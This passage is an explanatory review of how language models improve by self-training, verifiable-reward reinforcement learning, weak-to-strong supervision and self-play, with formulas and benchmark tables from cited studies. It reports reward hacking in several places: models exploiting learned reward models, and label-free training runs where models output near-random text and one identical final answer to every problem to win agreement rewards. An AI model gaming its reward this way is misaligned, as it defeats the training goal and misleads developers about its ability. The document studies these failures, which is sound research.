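# How far a language model can improve by learning from itself, from weaker models and from different ones

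## What a model's ceiling is, and how training moves it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Asking the same question a hundred times may produce a hundred different answers, some right and some wrong.

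Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which for the widely used DeepSeek-V3-Base was 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). In post-training, they fine-tune it with methods such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*). These methods adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make some answers more likely. Other answers become less likely, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

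Much post-training once relied on people to write or grade the answers. A model can also learn from its own answers, problems it sets itself, a weaker model's labels or a different model's outputs. Researchers use "ceiling" for several quantities, and training can raise one without raising the others, so how far a model can improve in these ways depends on which quantity is meant. Most of the experiments involve open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to much larger systems.

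### Three ceilings

Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of problems a model gets right when it answers each one once. On a single problem, it equals the total probability the model assigns to correct answers.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

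pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In ten attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve the first at least once, and has an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third. A hundred attempts raise the chance on the third to 39%.

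Coverage on a whole benchmark is the average of the formula's results for each problem. Two models can therefore both score 20% on a single attempt but differ widely in coverage. If one has a 20% chance of solving each problem, its coverage in ten attempts is 89%. If the other always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its coverage stays at 20% however many attempts it gets. Single-attempt accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference, even though training can draw far more out of the first model than the second.

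In practice nobody knows p exactly. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and averaged this quantity over problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If two of ten answers are right, the estimate for k = 5 is 0.78. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula gives 0.67, and this method gives too low an estimate on average.

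Coverage measures what a model could deliver to someone able to recognise a right answer. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the unit tests to pick the best of a hundred attempts. When they instead picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gap between accuracy and coverage therefore could not be closed without the tests.

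Coverage is hard to interpret without its k, because even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, a model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the successful answers to school-level problems that a base model (a model as it stands before the training under study) solved less than 5% of the time. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning, which suggests that lucky guesses did not account for much of the coverage there. A higher sampling "temperature", which spreads the draws over less probable tokens, tends to lower single-attempt accuracy and raise coverage at large k.

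*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) defines the strong ceiling as the score a strong model reaches after fine-tuning on correct labels. The paper compares this with the score of a student, the same strong model fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels. It reports the "performance gap recovered", which is the fraction of the distance from the weak model's score to the strong ceiling that the student covers. The strong ceiling is measured with one training recipe, and a better recipe can raise it. In one experiment, on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of fine-tuning without labels, and gave the ceiling model the same round to keep the comparison fair.

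### Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with example answers. For each pair, it adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of each token in the example answer, given the tokens before it. Every example carries the same weight, whether it is right or wrong, so the result depends on who wrote and checked the examples. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of answers that the model would almost never have produced, so it can increase coverage. DeepSeek-AI argues that people often leave out the steps in which they check and reconsider their work, so a model that imitates human examples may not learn those steps. A variant, rejection sampling fine-tuning, takes the example answers from the model itself and keeps only those whose final answer is correct.

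Distillation is fine-tuning in which another model, the teacher, supplies the examples. Yue and colleagues examine a typical case, in which the student is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the examples are long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which is built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. The student can also be trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than a finished text. Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek-AI found that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. The same may be true of other recent base models, which makes it harder to claim that any of them improved without outside help.

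Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model samples complete answers to a question, called rollouts, a verifier judges each one, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. In RLVR the verifier is a program, though in other methods it may be another model or the model itself. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the name, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For mathematics, their program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. For instruction-following, it ran a separate check for each type of constraint. DeepSeek-AI used a compiler and a set of test cases to judge code. It chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because, over long training, a model tends to find poor answers that the reward model scores highly. A program that checks only the final answer also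 has a weakness, because it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a proof.

Most of the RLVR work of recent years relies on a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of G rollouts, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and the verifier gives each a reward r_i. The method then computes an "advantage" for every rollout, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

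A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. To limit the size of the change, the method caps the benefit from moving an answer's probability too far in one update, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

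If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, each r_i equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then contributes only the drift penalty to the update. This holds even when all 16 answers are wrong, because the method learns from differences in reward within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about the same formula.

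Coverage therefore determines which problems RLVR can use directly. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. This is 97% for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time and 8% for one that it solves 0.5% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) discards questions on which the group is all right or all wrong and samples new ones until the batch is full. This saves computation but does nothing for the hard questions. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it also pulls training towards problems of medium difficulty, and instead varies the number of samples per question. Neither method can get a reward from a problem that the model never solves. Progress on such a problem has to come indirectly, from skills that the model learns on other problems.

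### Where the signal comes from

*DeepSeekMath* describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. The methods differ in where the answers come from, what judges them, and how strongly each judgement changes the parameters. On this view, a model's ceiling depends more on the source of the information than on the choice of algorithm. The table shows what each source could do in principle.

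| Source of the signal | What it can supply | Ceiling it might move |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A choice among answers it already produces | Single-attempt accuracy, up towards coverage |
| A program | A check against a known answer, a test or the rules of proof | Single-attempt accuracy; for coverage the evidence conflicts |
| A weaker model | Labels or critiques, some of them wrong | Single-attempt accuracy, up towards the strong ceiling |
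| A different model | Answers that the learner rarely or never samples | Coverage, and perhaps the strong ceiling |

A model that judges its own answers gets no information from outside. It can still improve if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them, because training can then shift probability from wrong answers to right ones. The room for improvement is the gap between accuracy and coverage. In the Codex results, a crude form of self-judgement, using the model's own log-probabilities, closed only a small part of that gap.

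A program that checks a model's answers can tell it something it did not know, which is whether a particular answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with rewards from such checks, without fine-tuning it on worked examples, and raised its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training also lets a model solve problems that its base could not solve even in many attempts, and a gain in single-attempt accuracy cannot settle the question.

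When a strong model learns from a weaker one, some of its training labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues reason that the weak model only has to indicate which task to perform, because the strong model can apply what it learned in pretraining. But the strong model may also learn to copy the weak model's mistakes. The strong ceiling is defined as the strong model's score when trained on correct labels, so training on weak labels normally leaves the model below that ceiling.

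A different model can supply answers that the learner would not sample, even if it is no stronger overall. Suppose two models each solve 60 problems out of 100, and 40 of those are the same. Together they solve 80, and each solves 20 that the other doesn't. The learner may not be able to learn from the other model's solutions, though, and training also needs a way to tell which model to trust when they disagree.

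## Training a model on answers it judges to be good

In self-training, developers sample many answers from a model, use the model's judgement to pick the good ones, and train it to produce more like them. The method relies on what the model already contains.

STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, fine-tuned a model on its own worked solutions but kept only those that reached a known answer, so it needed an answer key. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, from the same year, replaced the key with the model's most common answer to each question. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model score its own replies and trained it to favour the high-scoring ones. These early methods ran for one or a few rounds. Since 2025 researchers have run the same loop of answering, judging and training as reinforcement learning for hundreds or thousands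 of steps, which is long enough to see the gains stop and often reverse.

### One round of self-training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, break a round into three steps:

1. Generation. They sample 128 answers to each question.
2. Verification. They show the same model each question with one of its answers and ask for a judgement. In one version the model labels the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" serves as the score. In another it writes a short justification and then gives a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. They also tried a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.
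3. Update. They discard the answers that score below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest.

The updated model then generates and judges the answers for the next round.

Discarding answers is a special case of reweighting them. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and û(x, y) is the model's own score for that answer, the reweighted distribution is

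f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y))

where w turns a score into a weight. For filtering, w is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. For reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, w is exp(û/β), and a smaller β allows a larger change.

The generation-verification gap is the improvement that this reweighting brings:

gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

For questions with a right answer, J is average single-attempt accuracy. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and four are right. It accepts three of the four right answers and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. Even a poor judge produces a positive gap on a question whenever it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the gap is zero, however strict the judge is.

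Song and colleagues measure the gap before any training because fine-tuning can raise a score for unrelated reasons. In their experiments, two models gained more in the first round than the gap could account for. The extra gain came from learning to write answers in the format the benchmark required.

They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 20/60, or one third. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are likely to be subtle, so the absolute gap understates how well it judges.

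### Where the gap exists and how fast it closes

Song and colleagues tested base models, without instruction tuning, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Newer models have replaced these, but few other experiments compare so many sizes under one procedure. The table gives the results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the researchers kept only answers that the model marked 8 or higher.

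| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 33% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 64% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 75% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap grows with pretraining compute, apart from a small dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that compute, at a different rate for each model family. The absolute gap follows no such trend, and 2.5 points is a modest gain for a 72-billion-parameter model.

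They conclude that small models, namely Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, cannot improve themselves. Their figures support this better for Qwen-1.5 than for the other two, since at some thresholds Qwen-2 gained up to 4.6 points and Llama-2 up to 2.3. The results also depend on how the model judges its answers. Filtering on the probability of the word "Correct" lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 by as much as 5.6 points, while filtering on a written judgement raised it by about 2. Different methods also catch different errors. Keeping only the answers that passed three kinds of check gave Qwen-2 72B a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for any single check.

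On some tasks, filtering a model's answers by its own judgments barely helped. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, which the models answered correctly between 7% and 41% of the time. Filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. A trivia answer includes no working to check, so a model that lacks the fact has little basis for judging the answer.

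On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only a few of the largest models gained much, even though checking a filled grid is far easier than filling it. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models did not improve. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking mathematics and few of people checking sudoku. If so, a model must have learned how to check a task to gain from judging its own answers, even when the task is easy to check in principle.

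Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as a fictional cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, but the two abilities usually converged with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the old ones collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

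A similar pattern appeared in large commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked for the scores of American basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of the right scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates also applied to the model's own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share that were right from 50% to about 87%.

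That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero gaps on trivia, and the most likely explanation is the choice of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, whereas in self-training the model produces the false answers, and it will probably accept its own fresh mistakes more readily than ones somebody else made up. They did not test self-training. They did find that models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as true, so a self-training filter built on those models' judgement would let outdated answers through.

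Even where there is a gap, repeated training closes it. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, this took about four rounds. When they used the probability of the word "Correct" as the score, one round eliminated the gap.

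With each round, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, which means its coverage shrank. The fall disappeared when Song and colleagues replaced the model's judgement with the true answers, and returned when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The loss of coverage therefore came from mistakes in judging. On some questions the judge approves a wrong answer, and training concentrates the model's probability on it at the expense of a right answer that the model used to give occasionally.

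### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) attribute the gains from self-training to good answers that a model already has but rarely gives under ordinary sampling. They define "sharpening" as training that makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates highest.

Their theory uses a simple self-reward, the log-probability that the base model gives to a whole answer:

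r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

Calculating the probability a model gives to an answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, can miss it. Suppose an answer begins with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. After X, the model has ten equally likely continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After Y, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding misses this answer because it chooses X first.

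A developer could instead sample N answers and keep the one with the highest log-probability, but this multiplies the computation needed for every question. The training method that Huang and colleagues analyse does this once, on a set of training questions, and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers so that it learns to give such answers in a single attempt. They count a model as sharpened if it gives the base model's most likely answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ, on all but a fraction ε of questions. If the base model has a single most likely answer and the trained model gives it with a probability above one half, greedy decoding is certain to find it.

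The method works only if the likeliest answer turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues express this with a coefficient, which is the average over questions of one divided by that answer's probability:

C = E[1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)]

y*(x) is the base model's most likely answer to question x. If that answer has a probability of 1% on every question, C is 100, and it takes about 100 samples to see the answer once. The paper calls C a coverage coefficient, but C differs from pass@k because it depends on the probability of the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong.

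One theorem gives an upper limit on the sampling that the method needs. If the model can represent the distribution of winning answers, the total number of samples required is at most of the order of

C · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²)

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between and ρ is the permitted chance of failure. Another theorem shows that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Filtering and fine-tuning is therefore close to the best possible method of this kind. A variant of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid the dependence on C, but only for models with a suitable structure. The worked case is a simplified linear model and not a neural network of the kind in use.

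These guarantees establish that training can find the answer the base model favours, but only experiments can show whether that answer is right. Huang and colleagues found that right answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in every combination of model and task they examined. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most likely of 50 answers to each question. Compared with greedy decoding before training, its accuracy rose in relative terms by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

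The self-reward can also favour worse answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the most likely answer is often a short one. On GSM8K, picking the most likely answer from a larger number of samples from GPT-3.5, an older model, led to more answers that skipped the working, and accuracy fell.

The exact solution to reinforcement learning on this self-reward, with a drift penalty of strength β, raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 1, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, so four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% end up at about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%.

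### Majority votes as labels

A program can extract the final number or expression from each answer to a mathematical problem and count how often each result appears. Many derivations can lead to the same result, so a result may be the most common even if no single derivation of it is likely. In Huang and colleagues' comparisons without training, majority voting generally improved accuracy more than choosing by log-probability.

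In majority-vote training, the winning result becomes a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct although nobody has checked it. Two questions show what happens. On question A, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. On question B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers in the remaining 20%. Training towards the majority, carried to its end, produces these results:

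| | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy before | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Single-attempt accuracy after | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Coverage in two attempts before | 64% | 51% | 57.5% |
| Coverage in very many attempts before | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage in any number of attempts after | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, while coverage at large k falls from 100% to 50%. With just two attempts per question, the untrained model does better than the trained one. On question B, the right answer was the model's second choice, and the trained model will never produce it, however many times it is sampled. The final accuracy equals the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right before training. If that share is lower than the model's average accuracy before training, the training makes the model worse.

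He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that training does move in this direction. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then fully optimising against the current vote would give

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, one update raises the probability of question A's right answer from 40% to 64% and that of question B's most likely wrong answer from 50% to 73%. Average accuracy rises from 35% to 40%. A real training step makes only part of this change, but He and colleagues show that repeated steps bring the majority answer's probability to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a paper from 2025, reaches the same conclusion and notes that this happens whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

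The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes, which holds if each vote counts enough samples. But with 32 samples on question A, the answer the model gives 30% of the time would beat the one it gives 40% of the time in about one vote in five. When the leading answers are close, early votes can therefore push the model towards either of them.

### Reinforcement learning without labels

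Majority votes fit easily into reinforcement learning. A program finds the most common answer in each group of rollouts, and each rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, and the vote takes almost no extra compute. In 2025 Zuo and colleagues introduced this reward as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model trains on the questions it is about to answer, without seeing their solutions.

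Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the same reward in longer runs in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts per problem, and measured single-attempt accuracy on competition problems outside those sets. Whichever set the model was trained on, its peak accuracy was about double the base model's. When the training set was MATH or past problems from the AIME competition, the peak roughly matched the accuracy from reinforcement learning with the true answers.

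The third set was about 17,400 harder problems collected for DAPO. On these, the label-free run at first matched the labelled run, which was trained with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, which at 16 problems a step is between a third and just over half of one pass through the data. Its peak accuracy was about 75% of the labelled run's final score. Its accuracy then fell sharply, while the labelled run kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar fall.

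The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had found an easier way to make its answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a 2026 paper, gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, one about how to prepare a sugar solution and the other about the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out both correctly but gave 0 as its final answer to each, and it earned the full reward.

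The convergence proof does not account for this. If every question settled on its own initial majority answer, accuracy would level off, as it does at 50% in the worked example. But all the questions share one set of parameters, and Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question also maximizes the training objective. The way reinforcement learning assigns credit probably makes the problem worse. Groups of rollouts with equal rewards stop contributing to training, so training comes to depend on the questions where rollouts still disagree, which are also those where the majority is least likely to be right.

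A collapse in one experiment might come from poor settings, so He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts for five kinds of self-reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller and newer model, on the DAPO problems. The settings changed how long the gains lasted, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even a run that combined all the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

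How a run failed depended on what the reward measured. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetitive text, because repetition makes the next token easy to predict. Runs that used majority voting or "self-certainty" as the reward deteriorated most slowly. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely.

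He and his colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH, using a reward based on its confidence, to see whether it was correcting its errors or only becoming more confident. In 22 cases the model kept its original answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. It switched from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Although this seems to be pure sharpening, it can still help on other problems. The researchers picked six problems on which the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, and trained the model on each one alone. The model grew more confident in its errors on those problems, but it went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. The researchers think training makes the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever it already favors the right answer. Two test problems are weak evidence of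 how common this is.

The practical remedies limit the training. Shafayat et al. suggest stopping when performance peaks, which can be detected with a small set of problems with known answers. He et al. report that very small training sets avoid the collapse because they change the model only locally, and recommend self-rewards for adapting a model to a particular set of test questions. They also found that the number of steps before collapse predicts how much a base model will gain from reinforcement learning with true answers, and they use it as a quick test of the model.

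Several systems in which a model also writes its own problems, including R-Zero and SeRL, train the solver with the same majority-vote reward. New questions alone do not remove the incentive to agree on a wrong answer.

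## Self-play: models that set their own problems

In self-training, a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as the model improves, because questions it always gets right no longer produce a training signal. In self-play, the model also writes new questions, so they can get harder as it improves. The idea comes from board games, where programs such as AlphaZero improved by playing against themselves.

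*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-play system into three roles. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and a verifier judges the attempt. One model may fill all three roles, which closes the loop, or a program may act as the verifier.

### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a base model and no training questions. One copy becomes the proposer, called the Challenger, and the other becomes the solver. Training alternates between the two.

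While the proposer trains, the solver stays frozen and answers each new question several times. Its most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, as in majority-vote training, and p is the share of answers that agree with it. The proposer's reward for the question is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The reward is highest, at 1, when half of the answers agree (p = 0.5). It falls to 0.4 when p is 0.8 and to 0 when all the answers agree. It also falls when the answers scatter, so a question with p = 0.3 earns 0.6. This reward is meant to produce questions that the solver gets right about half the time.

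On its own, this reward could lead the proposer to write the same good question repeatedly. R-Zero therefore groups the questions in a batch by how much their wording overlaps, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the group's share of the batch. With a penalty weight of 1, a question with p = 0.8 in a group that makes up a fifth of the batch receives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses min(p, 1 − p) as the uncertainty reward, which peaks at the same point but is half as large. A penalty of the same weight would therefore be twice as large relative to the reward.

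The proposer is then frozen and writes a pool of questions. The system keeps those for which p is close to one half, and the solver trains on them with the usual majority-vote reward. Both copies learn through GRPO, and the next iteration starts from the updated pair.

R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and by 7.54 points on general reasoning. General reasoning improved even though the training questions were mathematical. Some of that improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format, which Song and colleagues found could inflate the gain from the first round of self-training.

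### Checking answers by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replace the majority vote with a Python interpreter. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The model can practise three kinds of reasoning on this material:

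- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input, and the interpreter computes the output, so the answer key is correct by construction. The system discards programs that crash, load certain sensitive packages or give a different output on a second run. In abduction, more than one input may produce the given output, so the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input, and the answer is accepted if the output matches.

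In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or 0 if they all fail. A task that the solver completes in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it completes half the time earns 0.5. This favours the hardest tasks that the solver can still do, whereas R-Zero favours tasks of medium difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues started the system with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and averaged each model's scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 for 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for 14 billion. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every training task was about code. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points.

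The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, but the comparison is loose because the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Conventional instruction tuning also raises Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 7 points, from 39.8 for the released base version to 46.7 for the instruct version. Such tuning may therefore provide much of what self-play adds to a base model.

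### How long the gains last

R-Zero's developers reported their main gains after three iterations. When Li and colleagues reran the method for longer on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 at iteration 3 to 42.9 at iteration 5. The model scored 42.6 before R-Zero training, so the two further iterations erased almost all of the gain. Qwen3-8B-Base declined less over the same two iterations, from 54.7 to 53.1. SPIF, another self-play method, also levels off after its third iteration.

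*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on Qwen3-4B-Base over 15 rounds. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems from MATH. The bare loop generates questions and trains on the answers without selecting or weighting them.

| Method | Best accuracy | Round of the best | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0% | 4 | 28.9% |
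| Absolute Zero | 48.3% | 9 | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% | 9 | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% | 8 | 45.5% |

The paper also describes the run that peaks at round 4 as R-Zero, but its appendices identify that run as the bare loop and list R-Zero separately. R-Zero's peak at round 9 does not necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' peak at iteration 3, because the two groups used different training settings and tests.

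The decline that Wang and colleagues found for Absolute Zero may not apply when it uses its own code checks. They used one verifier for all the published methods, and the verifier in their own system is a majority vote. After 200 steps in Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on tasks like those they trained on, while the 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off.

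The bare loop lost coverage as well as accuracy. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Self-play therefore narrowed what the model could do even with repeated attempts, much as self-training on a fixed set does. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where performance peaked at round 5, and with Qwen3-4B on programming problems, where it peaked at round 6.

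### Why the loop stalls

One cause is that the questions become repetitive in ways the penalty doesn't detect. Suppose one problem is to find how many chickens and how many rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs in total, and another is to find how many motorcycles and how many cars make up 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. The wording differs, but both problems need the same pair of equations and have the same answer, six and four, so a solver that can do the first learns little from the second.

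Li and colleagues call this a "diversity illusion". They also point out that R-Zero compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to old questions in later iterations without penalty. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share of repeats in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty for repeated wording fell.

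R-Diverse changes both parts of the comparison. A code model translates each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, and a second model turns the function into a list of numbers, so that similar procedures get similar lists. The system stores these lists in a memory and penalises a new question for resembling any single old question or the whole collection. It also mixes earlier questions into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't forget old skills. Both kinds of repetition seem to matter, since removing the memory component lowered the final mathematics average from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the comparison by procedure lowered it to 50.5.

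Another explanation concerns the way the proposer and solver keep changing each other's targets. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, illustrate this with a toy model in which the solver has an ability φ and each question has a difficulty τ. The solver succeeds with probability

σ(φ − τ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ))

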